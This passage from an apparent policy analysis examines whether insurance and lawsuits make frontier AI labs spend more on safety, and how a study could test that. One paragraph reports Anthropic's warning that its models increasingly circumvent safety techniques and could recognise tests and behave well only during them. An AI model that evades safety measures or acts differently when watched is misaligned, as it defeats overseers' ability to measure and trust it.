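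Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole of that settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also disclosed that insuring its directors and officers is costing more, and that it has promised to cover some customers' legal losses without an upper limit. It warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The cyber chief of the insurer Liberty called this warning "a signal" (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

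Shavell showed that insurance can make a firm more careful only if the insurer sells it cover and can observe its care. An insurer that excludes AI claims does not ask for tests. The firm then bears the loss itself, which may make it more careful if it can pay but has little effect if it cannot. SpaceX told investors that it relies on its own funds for the costs of data breaches, so no insurer checks its precautions against breaches as a condition of cover.

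Safety may also become harder to observe. Anthropic warned that its models are getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". A documented test is weaker evidence for a court or an insurer if the model can recognise the test and behave well during it.

### What a credible study would compare

A study of cause and effect would need a consistent measure of safety effort over several years, such as the share of research staff who work on safety, the share of computing power used for safety tests, or the number of days outside testers have with a model before release. It would then compare labs affected by a legal change with similar unaffected labs, before and after the change.

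Some events come close to affecting one lab at a time:

- In July 2025 a judge let authors sue Anthropic as a class, which raised its possible copyright bill from millions of dollars to billions.
- In October 2026 an appeals court shielded xAI, but no other company, from Minnesota's ban on undressing tools.
- In the same month eight states sued only OpenAI over ChatGPT.

Each comparison has a flaw. The copyright ruling threatened Anthropic's finances without changing what the law required of its safety tests. xAI chose to sue, and a company that sues over a safety law may already spend more or less on safety than its rivals. The states probably chose OpenAI because its chatbot has the most users, and a company with more users has other reasons to add safeguards. Other labs also watch these cases and may change their conduct in response, which makes them imperfect points of comparison.

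There are also too few frontier labs to show reliably that a ruling changed safety spending. If a ruling applies to one lab out of five, there is a one in five chance that this lab will increase its spending the most even if the ruling has no effect. If it applies to two, the chance that both will increase their spending more than the other three is one in ten. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower, which a single comparison of five companies cannot provide.

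Comparing spending on two safety problems within each company would give more observations. American law clearly requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services, but it is unclear how far they must protect adults from a chatbot that encourages their delusions. A researcher could track spending on both problems at the same lab, so that rapid growth and competition would affect both. Because the two harms differ in severity, the study would have to compare how spending on each changes when a court rules, not the starting levels. It would also need internal budgets. The labs now give California and the EU's AI Office confidential reports on risk, but neither set of rules requires them to publish what they spend.
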